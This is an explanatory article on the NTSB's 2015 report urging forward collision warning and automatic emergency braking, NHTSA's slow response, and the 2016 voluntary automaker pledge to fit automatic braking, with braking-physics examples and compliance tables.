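# The NTSB's 2015 report on forward collision avoidance systems and the 2016 industry commitment on automatic emergency braking

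## What the report found about rear-end crashes and the technology

*The Use of Forward Collision Avoidance Systems to Prevent and Mitigate Rear-End Crashes* is a special investigation report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transportation accidents. The board adopted the report on May 19, 2015, and released it on June 8. It covers rear-end crashes and two technologies that can prevent them or make them less severe. One warns the driver, and the other brakes when the driver does not. The NTSB calls the two together a forward collision avoidance system.

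In its *Safety Recommendation* (2015), a letter to the federal regulator dated the day of the release, the NTSB said it had examined how common rear-end crashes were, how many people they killed, and how far the systems could have prevented them or made them less severe. The board had also reviewed the research on how well the systems worked, how many cars and trucks had them, and what might speed up their adoption. The NTSB (2023) later summarized its 2015 conclusion that the technologies were mature and reduced rear-end crashes. The board issued six new recommendations with the report, four to the regulator and two to vehicle makers.

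### Who investigates and who regulates

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but its recommendations are not binding, as Morgan (2015) noted in a news report on the release. Recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 recommendations that the board has closed. Congress set up the board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and took it out in 1974. *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that the department's own rules and operations may contribute to an accident, so the investigator should not belong to the department.

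The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets binding rules for cars under a 1966 law. As NHTSA explained in its 2024 braking rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a standard under that law must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. A manufacturer whose vehicles fall short of a standard must recall them and fix them free of charge.

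NHTSA also has a less coercive tool, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which tests new cars and publishes ratings of up to five stars so buyers can compare them. In the frontal test, NHTSA runs a car into a fixed barrier at 35 mph with instrumented dummies in the front seats, and five stars mean a chance of serious injury below 10 percent. In 2015 the stars covered only crash protection and rollover resistance, so a car with no collision warning system could still earn five. NHTSA listed crash avoidance equipment separately. Since the 2011 model year, it had shown on its website whether a model had certain recommended technologies, including forward collision warning, and whether they met the agency's performance criteria.

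### From sensor to brake

The forward collision avoidance systems on sale in 2015 scanned the road ahead with radar, lasers or cameras. A radar unit sends out a radio wave and times the echo to measure the distance to an object. Repeated measurements give the object's speed. A camera, usually behind the windshield near the mirror, takes images, and software finds and classifies the objects in them. NHTSA described radar and cameras in the 2023 proposal that preceded its braking rule.

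From these measurements the system can estimate the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed:

time to collision = gap between the vehicles ÷ closing speed

When a crash looks imminent, forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration, but it does not apply the brakes. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), called "autonomous emergency braking" in the 2015 documents, does. It applies the brakes if the driver has not braked (crash imminent braking) and adds force if the driver has braked too gently (dynamic brake support). Both functions use systems that cars already had for other purposes. Electronic stability control can apply the brakes without a foot on the pedal, and the antilock system keeps the wheels from locking.

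A hypothetical example shows how little time there is. A car doing 60 mph comes up behind one doing 20 mph, 176 feet ahead. The closing speed is 40 mph, or 58.7 feet per second, so the time to collision is 3.0 seconds. Suppose the warning sounds when the time to collision falls to 2.1 seconds, the latest moment that still earns points in the test described in *Front crash prevention*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The gap is then 123 feet.

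- A driver who brakes one second after the warning has 1.1 seconds and about 65 feet left. To lose 40 mph in that space the car must slow at 58.7 ÷ (2 × 1.1), or 26.7 feet per second squared. That is about 0.83 g, hard braking on a dry road.
- A driver who takes a second and a half has 35 feet left and would need 1.5 g, more than ordinary tires can deliver. The cars will collide. But braking at 0.8 g over those 35 feet still brings the closing speed at impact down from 40 mph to about 28.

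The word "mitigate" in the report's title refers to the second outcome, which is important for interpreting the benefit estimates below. The example also shows why half a second matters so much. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Prevention Technologies*, a summary of its earlier work on the subject, cited a 1992 study by the carmaker Daimler-Benz, which found that an extra half second of warning could prevent about 60 percent of rear-end collisions and a full second about 90 percent. Those figures assume that the driver uses the extra time. Automatic braking can work even if the driver doesn't react, which is the main argument for adding it to a warning.

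A system that brakes early for every possible threat will sometimes brake for nothing, and a car that stops hard on an open road is a hazard. Manufacturers combine data from several sensors to reduce false alarms, and a system may hold back its automatic braking if the driver is already steering away. Some systems of the time did not brake automatically for stationary objects. In FleetOwner's *NTSB calls for collision avoidance tech, but will regulators mandate it?* (2015), Alan Korn of Meritor WABCO, a supplier of truck brakes, said the next version of his company's product would add this feature. He said about a third of truck crashes involve a stationary object, such as a vehicle stopped in the road.

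NHTSA's check on the technology in mid-2015 covered only warnings. Under NHTSA's *FCW NCAP Test Procedure* (2013), a test driver approached a vehicle that had stopped, was braking or was moving more slowly. If the alert did not come in time, the driver braked or steered clear.

### The crashes

The NTSB's one-page public notice, *Addressing Deadly Rear-End Crashes* (2015), reports that almost half of all two-vehicle crashes between 2012 and 2014 were rear-end crashes, and that they killed more than 1,700 people a year. News accounts of the report add about half a million injuries a year, and Gardner Web's *NTSB Urges Carmakers to Adopt Collision Avoidance Systems* gives a total of 1.7 million rear-end crashes for 2012. That works out to roughly one death for every thousand crashes, so the toll is large because rear-end crashes are so common.

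NHTSA's table for all vehicle types lists a somewhat higher total for 2012, 1,847,000, possibly because it includes pile-ups of three or more vehicles. The same table shows that fatal rear-end crashes increased while the board was studying the problem, from 1,692 in 2010 to 1,971 in 2014.

The safety notice cites a 2007 NHTSA study in which 87 percent of rear-end crashes involved a driver who was not paying attention to the traffic ahead. This is probably the most important number in the case for the technology, since an alarm can help a driver who is looking elsewhere. However, inattention can occur alongside other causes. The trucking magazine CCJ, in *NTSB recommends collision avoidance systems on all new vehicles*, quotes a longer list from the report, which includes unsafe speed, fatigue, poor visibility and unexpected traffic movements. A warning is less helpful to a driver who has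 already seen the danger but is going too fast to stop.

The board also drew on nine rear-end crashes that it had investigated between 2012 and 2014, which killed 28 people and injured 90. According to CCJ, the board described them as more catastrophic than the typical rear-end crash. It could use these cases to study how a severe crash unfolds and where a warning or automatic braking might have prevented it, but it needed national data to estimate what share of all crashes the equipment would prevent.

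### How much the systems might have helped

The press reported several figures in June 2015, and they do not all measure the same thing. The most widely covered was more than 80 percent, which both Morgan and Claims Journal gave as the share of deaths and injuries that the systems might have mitigated. The electronics trade site eeNews Europe reported a count of deaths instead, in *NTSB: Say 'Yes' now to collision avoidance in vehicles*. CCJ broke the benefit down by the type of striking vehicle.

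| Estimate | Crashes | Outcome | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 80% | Rear-end crashes that kill about 1,700 people and injure half a million a year | Deaths and injuries mitigated | Morgan; Claims Journal |
| 2,200 of almost 3,500 (about 63%) | Two-vehicle rear-end crashes, 2011–2012 | Deaths prevented | eeNews Europe |
| Almost 94% | Cases in which a passenger vehicle struck another vehicle | Injuries reduced or made less severe | eeNews Europe |
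| 87.1% | Two-vehicle crashes, 2011–2012, in which a single-unit truck struck another vehicle | Injuries prevented or made less severe | CCJ |
| 79% | Two-vehicle crashes, 2011–2012, in which a tractor-trailer struck another vehicle | Injuries prevented or made less severe | CCJ |

The 63 percent and the 80 percent can both be right. The 63 percent covers only deaths prevented, while the 80 percent also includes mitigation. That is a much easier standard to meet, because a crash need only hurt someone less than it did, as with the driver in the example above who hits at 28 mph instead of 40. There were also about 300 injuries for every death, so a percentage that combines the two mostly reflects injuries and reveals almost nothing about deaths. Some of the coverage blurred this distinction. In *NTSB wants crash avoidance technology in all cars*, Lowy wrote for the Associated Press that 80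 percent of the deaths and injuries could be "prevented or lessened", which a quick reader will take to mean four deaths in five. That would be 2,800 of the 3,500 deaths, 600 more than the board's own count.

CCJ reports 93.7 percent for two-vehicle crashes in general, while eeNews Europe applies "almost 94%" to crashes in which a passenger vehicle struck the other vehicle. The eeNews Europe reading is more likely, because CCJ itself contrasts the number with the two figures for trucks.

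None of these accounts includes the NTSB's method for calculating its percentages, so readers cannot tell what the board assumed about speeds, road conditions or the quality of the equipment. All of the estimates are also for a fleet in which every striking vehicle has the system, and a requirement for new vehicles would take many years to achieve that.

A later NHTSA calculation suggests that the death count depends heavily on which crashes are included. The board's 2,200 deaths over two years come to about 1,100 a year. In its 2023 proposal, NHTSA estimated that AEB could potentially address 394 deaths a year in collisions with a vehicle ahead, based on data from 2016 to 2019. The agency counted only crashes between two light vehicles, excluding any that involved a heavy truck or in which the driver tried to swerve. It called some of these exclusions conservative. Trucks alone make a large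 difference to such a count. In NHTSA's figures for 2019, vehicles other than cars and light trucks, a group that includes heavy trucks, were about 5 percent of the striking vehicles in rear-end crashes with injuries but 30 percent of those in fatal ones.

Estimates for warnings without automatic braking varied just as much. In 2008, NHTSA estimated that FCW would prevent 15 percent of rear-end crashes. By 2015, according to The Detroit Bureau, a modeling study by the agency put its effectiveness at 51 percent overall, 75 percent when the vehicle ahead had stopped and 42 percent when it was slowing down. A 2017 IIHS study of real crashes put it at 27 percent. The board had good grounds in 2015 to conclude that the equipment worked, but how well it worked was much less certain than a figure like 93.7 percent suggests.

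### How few vehicles had them

Of the 684 passenger vehicle models on sale in the United States in 2014, four (0.6 percent) had a complete forward collision avoidance system as standard equipment. According to eeNews Europe, they were the Mercedes-Benz G-Class and the Subaru Forester, Outback and Legacy. This count of models does not measure how many cars people bought with the equipment.

The technology was more widely available as an option than as standard equipment. According to Gardner Web, the board counted 319 models, nearly half of the market, that offered at least a collision warning, but it was an extra-cost option on 92 percent of them. The Detroit Bureau put the usual price at $1,000 or more. It also reported that the option was typically available on expensive cars, in a package with features such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Manufacturers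 often bundled it with features unrelated to safety, which raised the price further.

The NTSB blamed weak incentives and low public awareness for the technology's slow spread. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, argued for making it standard equipment by saying, "You don't pay extra for your seatbelt," a line that nearly every outlet printed. Readers of The Detroit Bureau pointed out that buyers do pay for seat belts, in the price of the car. But when the technology is standard, every buyer gets it, including those who have never heard of it and those who would have skipped the optional package.

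The systems were somewhat more common in trucks and buses. FleetOwner reports the board's estimate that 8 to 10 percent of the commercial market had them in 2013. Korn thought the share was higher by mid-2015 and might approach 20 percent of new highway tractors, the heaviest class, by the end of that year. Korn's company sold the equipment, so the forecast deserves some caution, but the reason behind it is plausible: fleets that tried the systems kept buying them because crashes cost trucking companies money. Commercial vehicles had no equivalent of NCAP, so truck makers that fitted the systems received no government rating for doing so.

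## The criticism of NHTSA and the six recommendations

The 2015 report's sharpest criticism was of NHTSA. The board wrote that "slow and insufficient action" by NHTSA, along with a lack of incentives for manufacturers, had contributed to the "ongoing and unacceptable frequency" of rear-end crashes (quoted in full in Berg, 2015, *Safety Board Calls for Action on Collision Avoidance Systems*). NHTSA had not developed performance standards, which set out what a system must do in a defined test, and had not required the systems in cars or commercial vehicles. The board's earlier recommendations support this criticism much better for trucks and buses than for cars.

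### Twenty years of requests

On January 9, 1995, nine vehicles collided in dense fog on Interstate 40 near Menifee, Arkansas, and five people died. In a letter that December, the NTSB examined whether a collision warning would have helped in this crash and two others. In one of the others, near Weatherford, Texas, a tractor-trailer doing about 55 mph had run into a van doing about 15. A warning system would have sounded when the truck was 242 feet behind the van, the distance the truck covered in three seconds. A driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked fully would have slowed to the van's speed with 24 feet to spare. But the truck driver was fatigued, and the board conceded that a tired driver would probably have reacted later, in which case the warning might only have made the crash less severe.

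In 1995 the board asked for trials rather than a requirement. It thought the existing systems might be adequate for cars, but a heavy truck at 65 mph can need 500 feet or more to react and stop, so a warning could easily come too late. It also accepted that trucking companies could not adopt largely untested equipment without disrupting their business. In recommendation H-95-44, it asked the Department of Transportation to sponsor trials in truck fleets with the Intelligent Transportation Society of America, an association that promotes transportation technology, and to use the results in demonstrations and training. In August 1999 the board closed the request as unacceptable because the department had not acted on it. According to a footnote in the summary of the board's next report on the subject, NTSB (2001), the department began a field test of collision warnings on trucks that November.

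The next report, a 2001 special investigation, followed nine more rear-end crashes that had killed 20 people and injured 181. It focused mainly on trucks and buses, which made up 3 percent of vehicles in 1999 but were involved in 40 percent of fatal rear-end collisions. The NTSB asked the department to set performance standards for collision warning and adaptive cruise control on new commercial vehicles (H-01-6) and new passenger cars (H-01-8). The standards were to cover, at a minimum, obstacle detection distance, the timing of alerts, and guidelines on the form of warnings. For commercial vehicles only, the board also recommended requiring a collision warning system on every new vehicle once the standards existed (H-01-7).

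The NTSB first included automatic braking in its requests to NHTSA in 2008, after a motorcoach hit an overturned truck near Osseo, Wisconsin. Heavy Duty Trucking's *NTSB Recommends Mandatory Safety Technology* reported that the board thought a warning system with active braking on the bus might have made the collision less severe or prevented it. In H-08-15, the board asked NHTSA to find out whether such systems and electronic stability control would reduce commercial vehicle accidents, and to require them if they did.

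News accounts of the 2015 report counted a dozen recommendations in 20 years, and The Detroit Bureau added that ten of them came from the 2001 investigation. That investigation produced eleven, but one concerned traffic queues at highway work zones, so the board probably left it out. The other two are then most likely H-95-44 and H-08-15. If so, the count is less damning than it sounds, because only four of the twelve were requests for federal standards or requirements. Seven were for publicity or driver training, and the board sent six of those to others, such as vehicle makers and trucking associations.

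### The verdicts of June 2015

The NTSB publishes a status for each recommendation. "Open" means the board still expects action, "closed" means it has finished with the request, and the rest of the label records the board's opinion of the response. In its June 8, 2015, letter to NHTSA, the board closed all four requests for standards or requirements.

| Request | What the board had asked for | Status before | Status from June 2015 |
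| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H-01-6 | Performance standards for new commercial vehicles | Open, Unacceptable Response | Closed, Unacceptable Action/Superseded |
| H-01-7 | Collision warning required on new commercial vehicles | Open, Unacceptable Response | Closed, Unacceptable Action |
| H-01-8 | Performance standards for new passenger cars | Open, Unacceptable Response | Closed, Acceptable Alternate Action |
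| H-08-15 | Study of warning with active braking, and of stability control, on commercial vehicles; a requirement if they work | Open, Acceptable Response | Closed, Unacceptable Action |

The three failures all concern commercial vehicles. In a filing on heavy vehicles, NTSB (2023) attributed them to "a decade of inaction" by NHTSA. Even here the history is a little mixed, because the board had rated NHTSA's response to H-08-15 acceptable until the day it closed the request.

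The board was lenient on cars. NHTSA had never issued the standards described in H-01-8, but the NTSB said it accepted the agency's alternative because NHTSA had funded and carried out a good deal of research on how a warning should work, and carmakers had used the resulting guidelines in their designs. The same filing, written in 2023, describes H-01-8 as a request to require warning systems on all new passenger vehicles. The text in the 2015 letter, which matches the 2001 original, is a request only for performance standards. The difference matters because NHTSA had required nothing, which the board could hardly have called an acceptable alternative to a requirement.

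In 2015 the board criticized NHTSA for being slow to require the systems in passenger vehicles, but none of these earlier recommendations had asked the agency to require them.

### The four new requests to NHTSA

In H-15-4, the board asked NHTSA to develop and apply test procedures for cars at various speeds, including high speeds and large differences in speed between the two vehicles. These last two conditions are separate, since a car doing 70 mph behind a truck doing 60 is closing at only 10 mph, while the same car approaching a stationary queue is closing at 70. The NTSB later explained that it wanted the tests to be more like real fatal crashes.

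A car braking at 0.8 g needs about 26 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 176 feet from 65 mph. To avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at the higher speed, the system has to recognize it from nearly seven times as far away, so a good result in a slow test is weak evidence of how the system will perform on a highway. In 2024, after issuing its braking rule, NHTSA asked the board to close H-15-4.

In H-15-5, the board asked NHTSA to complete, "as soon as possible", the performance standards and test procedures for forward collision avoidance systems on commercial vehicles. This recommendation replaced H-01-6 and added automatic braking. The board has since repeated the request in seven crash reports, most recently in September 2025.

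In H-15-6, the board recommended adding a scale to the five-star system that rated how well each forward collision avoidance system performed. *New Car Assessment Program* (2015) set out NHTSA's January 2015 proposal to add the two forms of automatic braking to the three technologies it recommended to car buyers. *Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx unveils plan to add two automatic emergency braking*, the department's announcement in Vehicle Service Pros, described the list of recommended technologies as a checklist. Such a list did not distinguish a system that barely met NHTSA's criteria from an excellent one. A scale would give manufacturers a reason to keep improving systems that already passed.

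Under H-15-7, once the H-15-6 scale existed, NHTSA was to put the rating on the Monroney label, the price and information sticker required on new cars. Buyers would then see the rating on the car, whereas they had to look up the checklist online.

### The two requests to vehicle makers

The board sent the other two recommendations to 30 manufacturers of cars, trucks and buses. They included Ford, BMW, Ferrari, Aston Martin, Daimler Trucks and Subaru's parent company, which already fitted the complete system as standard on three models.

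In recommendation H-15-8, the NTSB asked vehicle manufacturers to make forward collision avoidance systems standard on all new vehicles, with forward collision warning as the minimum. The request was modest for the many carmakers that already offered a warning as an option, and it set no deadline.

Under H-15-9, manufacturers were to install automatic emergency braking (AEB) on all new vehicles once NHTSA had published performance standards for it. No such standards existed in June 2015, so until NHTSA wrote them, a manufacturer could comply fully without installing AEB on any vehicle.

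One argument for asking for warnings first was that a false alarm is less dangerous than false braking. When the report came out, NHTSA was investigating complaints that the automatic brakes on newer Jeep Grand Cherokees came on for no reason, according to the Associated Press story carried by EE World. A common standard could have set a limit on false braking. Still, the condition made automatic braking, the more valuable half of the technology, depend on the agency the board had just criticized for being slow.

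It is also unclear what "performance standard" means in H-15-9. If the board meant a binding federal rule requiring AEB, manufacturers would have had to comply anyway, and the recommendation would have added little beyond an earlier start. The NTSB wrote in 2023 that it had expected the systems to meet the test criteria NHTSA had developed for NCAP. If those criteria were the standard, the wait would be much shorter, because NHTSA had already proposed to add AEB to the program. But NCAP criteria are voluntary, and none of the four requests to NHTSA was for a binding AEB standard for cars.

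### A plan without a mandate

None of the four new recommendations to NHTSA asked it to require the systems on passenger cars, a point much of the press missed. Three were about testing and rating the systems, and the fourth, H-15-5, was about commercial vehicles. Even in H-15-5, the board wrote of developing and applying standards and did not use the word "require". Yet Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls for US to Mandate Collision-Avoidance Systems* said the board wanted the federal government to make the systems compulsory on all new vehicles, and *NTSB Urges U.S. To Mandate Advanced Braking* had the same message in its headline.

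The mistake is understandable. The board had criticized NHTSA for not requiring the technology, and the second of those articles reported that since 2012 the board had been urging NHTSA to mandate new safety technologies. The board also wanted the systems on every new vehicle, which sounds like a mandate, but it addressed that recommendation to the manufacturers.

The omission looks deliberate, because the board explicitly requested a requirement elsewhere in the same letter to NHTSA. It repeated two 2011 recommendations on stability control for commercial vehicles over 10,000 pounds, one of which, H-11-8, uses the words "require the installation". Stability control matters for collision avoidance because a heavy vehicle can go out of control if the driver swerves during automatic braking. NHTSA issued a stability control rule that same month, but only for truck tractors and certain buses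 over 26,000 pounds. The NTSB judged this unacceptable because it left out so many vehicles.

In 2023, the NTSB explained its reasoning for cars as a "two-pronged" plan. The first part was to get the equipment into new cars quickly by asking manufacturers directly, through H-15-8 and H-15-9. The second was to use NCAP to improve it over time, with harder tests (H-15-4) and ratings that buyers would see (H-15-6 and H-15-7). The board described this plan as an alternative to the 2001 approach.

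The explanation dates from eight years later, but it fits the recommendations and makes sense as a strategy. A fixed standard gives a manufacturer little reason to do more than pass, while a rating scale can reward each improvement. The weakness is that nobody had to act, so carmakers could keep selling the equipment as an option and NHTSA could leave its star ratings unchanged. By 2023 the board had rated the manufacturers' overall response acceptable and NHTSA's response on all three NCAP requests unacceptable.

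### The replies

NHTSA welcomed the recommendations. In the statement Morgan reported, it pointed to steps it had already taken, including its plans to add automatic braking to NCAP. That change was still a proposal, and NHTSA had declined to propose a mandate with it. NHTSA's administrator, Mark Rosekind, was a former member of the NTSB.

Rosekind gave a fuller defense on August 3, in a letter to Congressman Hank Johnson, who had urged a requirement for commercial vehicles. NHTSA (2015) argued that it had to validate a safety system through research and testing before mandating it. The agency was monitoring more than 100 truck tractors equipped with warning and automatic braking systems, each for about a year, and expected to publish the results in 2016. Systems that could brake for a stationary vehicle were due on truck tractors later in 2015, and NHTSA planned to test those too. Rosekind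 also promised to consider H-15-4, H-15-6 and H-15-7 when the agency made its decision on NCAP.

A regulator needs evidence that a standard is practicable, and a truck system that did not respond to stopped vehicles had an obvious gap. But by its own account NHTSA had been researching the technology since 2007, and it was still developing its test procedures in 2015, when the European Union started to require automatic braking on new heavy vehicles.

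The board's chairman, Christopher Hart, had anticipated the argument for waiting in June, when he said that people had too often used the promise of next-generation technology to justify doing nothing and warned against "letting perfection become the enemy of the good". Better equipment is always on the way, so a regulator that waits for it will never act, and every car sold in the meantime may spend years on the road without any system. Hart's argument is weaker if an early standard locks in early technology, and FleetOwner noted that federal standards could conceivably stifle product development. A rating scale avoids most of that problem, since NHTSA can make the tests harder as the systems improve.

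Alan Korn of the brake supplier Meritor WABCO called the report an excellent summary but thought it made the industry look idle. He said suppliers were bringing out new and better systems without waiting for a standard, and the market was moving faster than a reader might think. He was probably right about the trend, but by his own forecast about four in five new highway tractors would still lack the equipment at the end of 2015. Korn expected NHTSA to start writing a rule within a couple of years. Fred Andersky of Bendix, the other main supplier, expected a proposal in 2017 or 2018. NHTSA published a proposed rule for heavy vehicles in July 2023.

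Other trucking companies and groups were divided, Transport Topics found. The trucking company Con-way had put Meritor WABCO's system on about 5,000 of its freight division's 8,700 tractors and reported 70 percent fewer rear-end collisions. That figure is Con-way's own and is far above the 16 to 25 percent reduction that University of Michigan researchers had estimated for NHTSA in 2012. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association opposed the recommendation. Its executive vice president, Todd Spencer, complained that the board was pushing technology while neglecting driver training. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, was undecided in June. By October it was urging manufacturers to make AEB standard on all new vehicles and asking the government to consider regulation, according to Transport Topics' *ATA Urges OEMs to Adopt Automatic Braking Systems*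 (2015).

The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, which represented most large carmakers, wanted the equipment to stay optional. Its vice president, Gloria Bergquist, told the Associated Press that almost two dozen driver aids were on sale and that some buyers might prefer a parking aid or a 360-degree camera. "Consumers should decide what they want and need," she said in the account EE World carried. The Alliance also told the agency that month that it opposed any government requirement for automatic braking, as Lowy reported in *Automakers commit to put automatic brakes in all cars* (2015).

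Manufacturers so often bundled the systems with other features that buyers did not have quite the free choice Bergquist described. The larger objection is that a buyer who turns down automatic braking in favor of a better camera also puts the people in the car ahead at risk of a rear-end crash.

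## The 2016 commitment by 20 automakers

In September 2015, about three months after the NTSB released its report, NHTSA and IIHS announced that 10 carmakers had agreed to make AEB standard on their new vehicles. On March 17, 2016, they announced a commitment by 20 carmakers. The 20, which included Toyota, General Motors, Maserati and Tesla, together had more than 99 percent of the US market.

The dates suggest that the report prompted the pledge, but there is no direct evidence that it did. NTSB (2023) noted that the pledge followed the report but did not claim credit for it. In the March announcement, IIHS (2016) instead cited mounting evidence that AEB reduced crashes in the United States and abroad as the reason for the pledge.

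Between the two announcements, NHTSA and IIHS worked out the details in meetings with carmakers and their trade associations, including the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, which had wanted AEB to stay optional and had opposed any government requirement. The pledge would make AEB standard without a government requirement.

Of the 194 most popular models on sale in March 2016, only 17 had automatic braking as standard and another 71 offered it in an options package, according to *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (Lowy, 2016).

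### The terms

Each company promised to put AEB, with forward collision warning, on at least 95 percent of the vehicles it built for the US market. The vehicles that counted toward the 95 percent expanded in three steps:

- From September 2022, they were vehicles with a gross vehicle weight rating (the maximum loaded weight for which a vehicle is designed) of up to 8,500 pounds. Companies could leave out those with manual transmissions.
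- From September 2024, manual transmissions counted too.
- From September 2025, the total also included vehicles of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds, such as the Ford F-250 pickup and the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 van.

The commitment set no interim targets. Companies reported their figures each year in a public docket, and the magazine Consumer Reports helped monitor them. The pledge covered both collision warnings and automatic braking, the subjects of recommendations H-15-8 and H-15-9, and the automakers made it without waiting for NHTSA to write performance standards. It did not cover dynamic brake support, which adds braking force when a driver brakes too gently.

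The performance test was easy. The collision warning had to meet two of NHTSA's three NCAP requirements. To test braking, IIHS drove a car toward a stationary target at 12 mph and again at 25 mph. The system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in either run, or by at least 5 mph in both. It could therefore pass by slowing a car from 12 mph to 2 and doing nothing at 25. In a letter to NHTSA, Center for Auto Safety (2016) and other consumer advocates pointed out that Honda was already selling cars that could stop from 40 mph without hitting a stationary vehicle.

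### What a cut of 10 mph is worth

A moving car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so the share of the energy that braking removes before impact is:

share removed = 1 − (impact speed ÷ initial speed)²

The table applies this formula to a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The last row uses 62 mph, the top speed in the 2024 federal braking standard.

| Initial speed | Impact speed | Energy removed | Energy left, compared with a 15 mph impact |
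| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 mph | 2 mph | 97% | 0.02 times |
| 25 mph | 20 mph | 36% | 1.8 times |
| 25 mph | 15 mph | 64% | 1 |
| 62 mph | 52 mph | 30% | 12 times |

Slowing from 62 mph to 52 removes almost three times as much energy as slowing from 25 to 15. But the energy left at impact does the damage, and a car has 12 times as much at 52 mph as at 15. If the two cars weigh the same and move together after the collision, each one's speed changes by half the impact speed, which is 7.5 mph in the slower crash and 26 mph in the faster one.

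The NTSB concluded in 2023 that the pledge's level of performance would have an "almost negligible impact on fatalities". It said the test did not address crashes at higher speeds and rewarded slowing down rather than avoiding the crash. This is a reasonable judgment of the minimum standard, since few people die in rear-end crashes at 25 mph, and slowing by 10 mph at deadlier speeds leaves most of the vehicle's kinetic energy.

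NHTSA's estimates were also low. According to the Center for Auto Safety's letter, the agency calculated in 2012 that crash imminent braking tested at 25 mph would save 38 to 63 lives a year. That is 2 to 4 percent of the 1,700 annual deaths the NTSB counted.

The test results could also apply to crashes at higher speeds. A car traveling at 62 mph behind one traveling at 37 mph is also closing at 25 mph, so slowing it by 10 mph would again remove 64 percent of the energy that the crash would release. This would require the system to work at highway speed, which the test did not check.

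### Speed against enforcement

NHTSA's main defense of the pledge was that it would make AEB standard an estimated three years sooner than a federal rule could. IIHS estimated that this would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. The crash estimate works out to about 9,000 a year, or half of one percent of the 1.7 million annual rear-end crashes. The gain is small partly because new cars replace old ones slowly.

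IIHS later raised its estimates to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries, based on research showing that AEB with a warning cut rear-end crashes by 50 percent rather than the 40 percent it had originally assumed. That change alone would raise the crash estimate to only about 35,000, so IIHS probably changed other assumptions too.

Two months before the March announcement, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, petitioned the agency for a rule requiring a warning and both forms of automatic braking on all light vehicles. Claybrook told Lowy that the long lead time was "all about the auto companies saving money", since they could avoid redesigning vehicles sooner than planned.

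Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Demand Federal Agency Act on Auto Safety Petition* (2016) called the pledge a "backroom deal". This was not entirely fair, because NHTSA had published minutes of its meetings with the industry, and Consumer Watchdog was among the groups at a separate meeting in January 2016, according to NHTSA in the Federal Register (2017).

Their objection about enforcement was much stronger. Unlike a federal standard, the pledge included no compliance tests or recalls, and the Center for Auto Safety warned that a company could drop its promise at any time without telling the public. According to the letter, such weak targets would "freeze" the technology at a low level.

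The petitioners also disputed the claim about speed. The first deadline was more than six years away, while Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx had recently said that writing a rule took three to four years. But his figure does not include the time carmakers then get to comply. NHTSA said the whole process, including the research beforehand, often takes six to ten years. Its later AEB rule supports the longer estimate. The agency proposed it in 2023 with compliance due in 2029, and is now seeking to extend the deadline to 2031.

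By law, NHTSA had 120 days to answer the petition. The petitioners sued in November 2016, when the answer was six months overdue (Public Citizen, *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*, 2016). NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2017. It argued that the pledge, NCAP and private ratings would together bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, and that it had no evidence of a market failure. It gave priority to other work, including an AEB rule for heavy vehicles, which it did not propose until 2023. It left open the possibility of a rule for cars if the pledge proved inadequate.

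This refusal makes it harder to compare the pledge with the later rule. Carmakers met the pledge's first deadline about six years before the rule's original one, twice the gain that NHTSA had predicted. But NHTSA had used the pledge as a reason not to start on a rule. If it had proposed one in 2016 and given carmakers six years to comply, as the pledge did, the requirement would also have taken effect in 2022. NHTSA might not have been ready in 2016 to write a rule as demanding as the later one, but the petitioners had asked only for tests that it already used or had developed in its research.

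### Who delivered, and when

In the first reporting year, which ended in August 2017, 30 percent of the 20 companies' new vehicles had qualifying AEB. The table gives percentages for eight of the companies, using NHTSA figures for 2017 and 2019 and IIHS figures for later years. Each year ends on August 31, and the percentages are for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds.

| Company | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
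| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toyota | 56 | 92 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Hyundai | 9 | 78 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ford | 1 | 65 | 91 | 98 | 98 |
| General Motors | 20 | 29 | 47 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6 | 10 | 14 | 96 | 96 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 5 | 39 | 99 | 100 |
| Maserati | 30 | 69 | 48 | 71 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 99 |

Tesla, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes-Benz had reached the target by August 2019. *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (IIHS, 2020) reports that ten companies had reached it by August 2020, but five others had AEB on fewer than half of their vehicles. Maserati's share had fallen by 21 percentage points in a year, which did not break the agreement because there were no interim targets. Jaguar Land Rover's share was listed as zero, which is misleading because Consumer Reports found that AEB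 was standard on all its 2021 models. The company had not reported that its systems met the pledge's requirements.

All 20 companies met the target for lighter vehicles by August 2023. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) lists the last five as General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati and Porsche.

Some of the increase in AEB would have happened without the pledge. By May 2016, Toyota already planned to have AEB on 25 of its 30 models by the end of 2017. The pledge probably made more difference to the companies that moved late. Stellantis equipped 14 percent of its vehicles with AEB in 2020, 43 percent in 2021 and 96 percent in 2022, just before the deadline. Model redesigns and IIHS's safety awards may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the unenforceable pledge also had some effect, perhaps because the annual figures made slow companies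 easy to identify.

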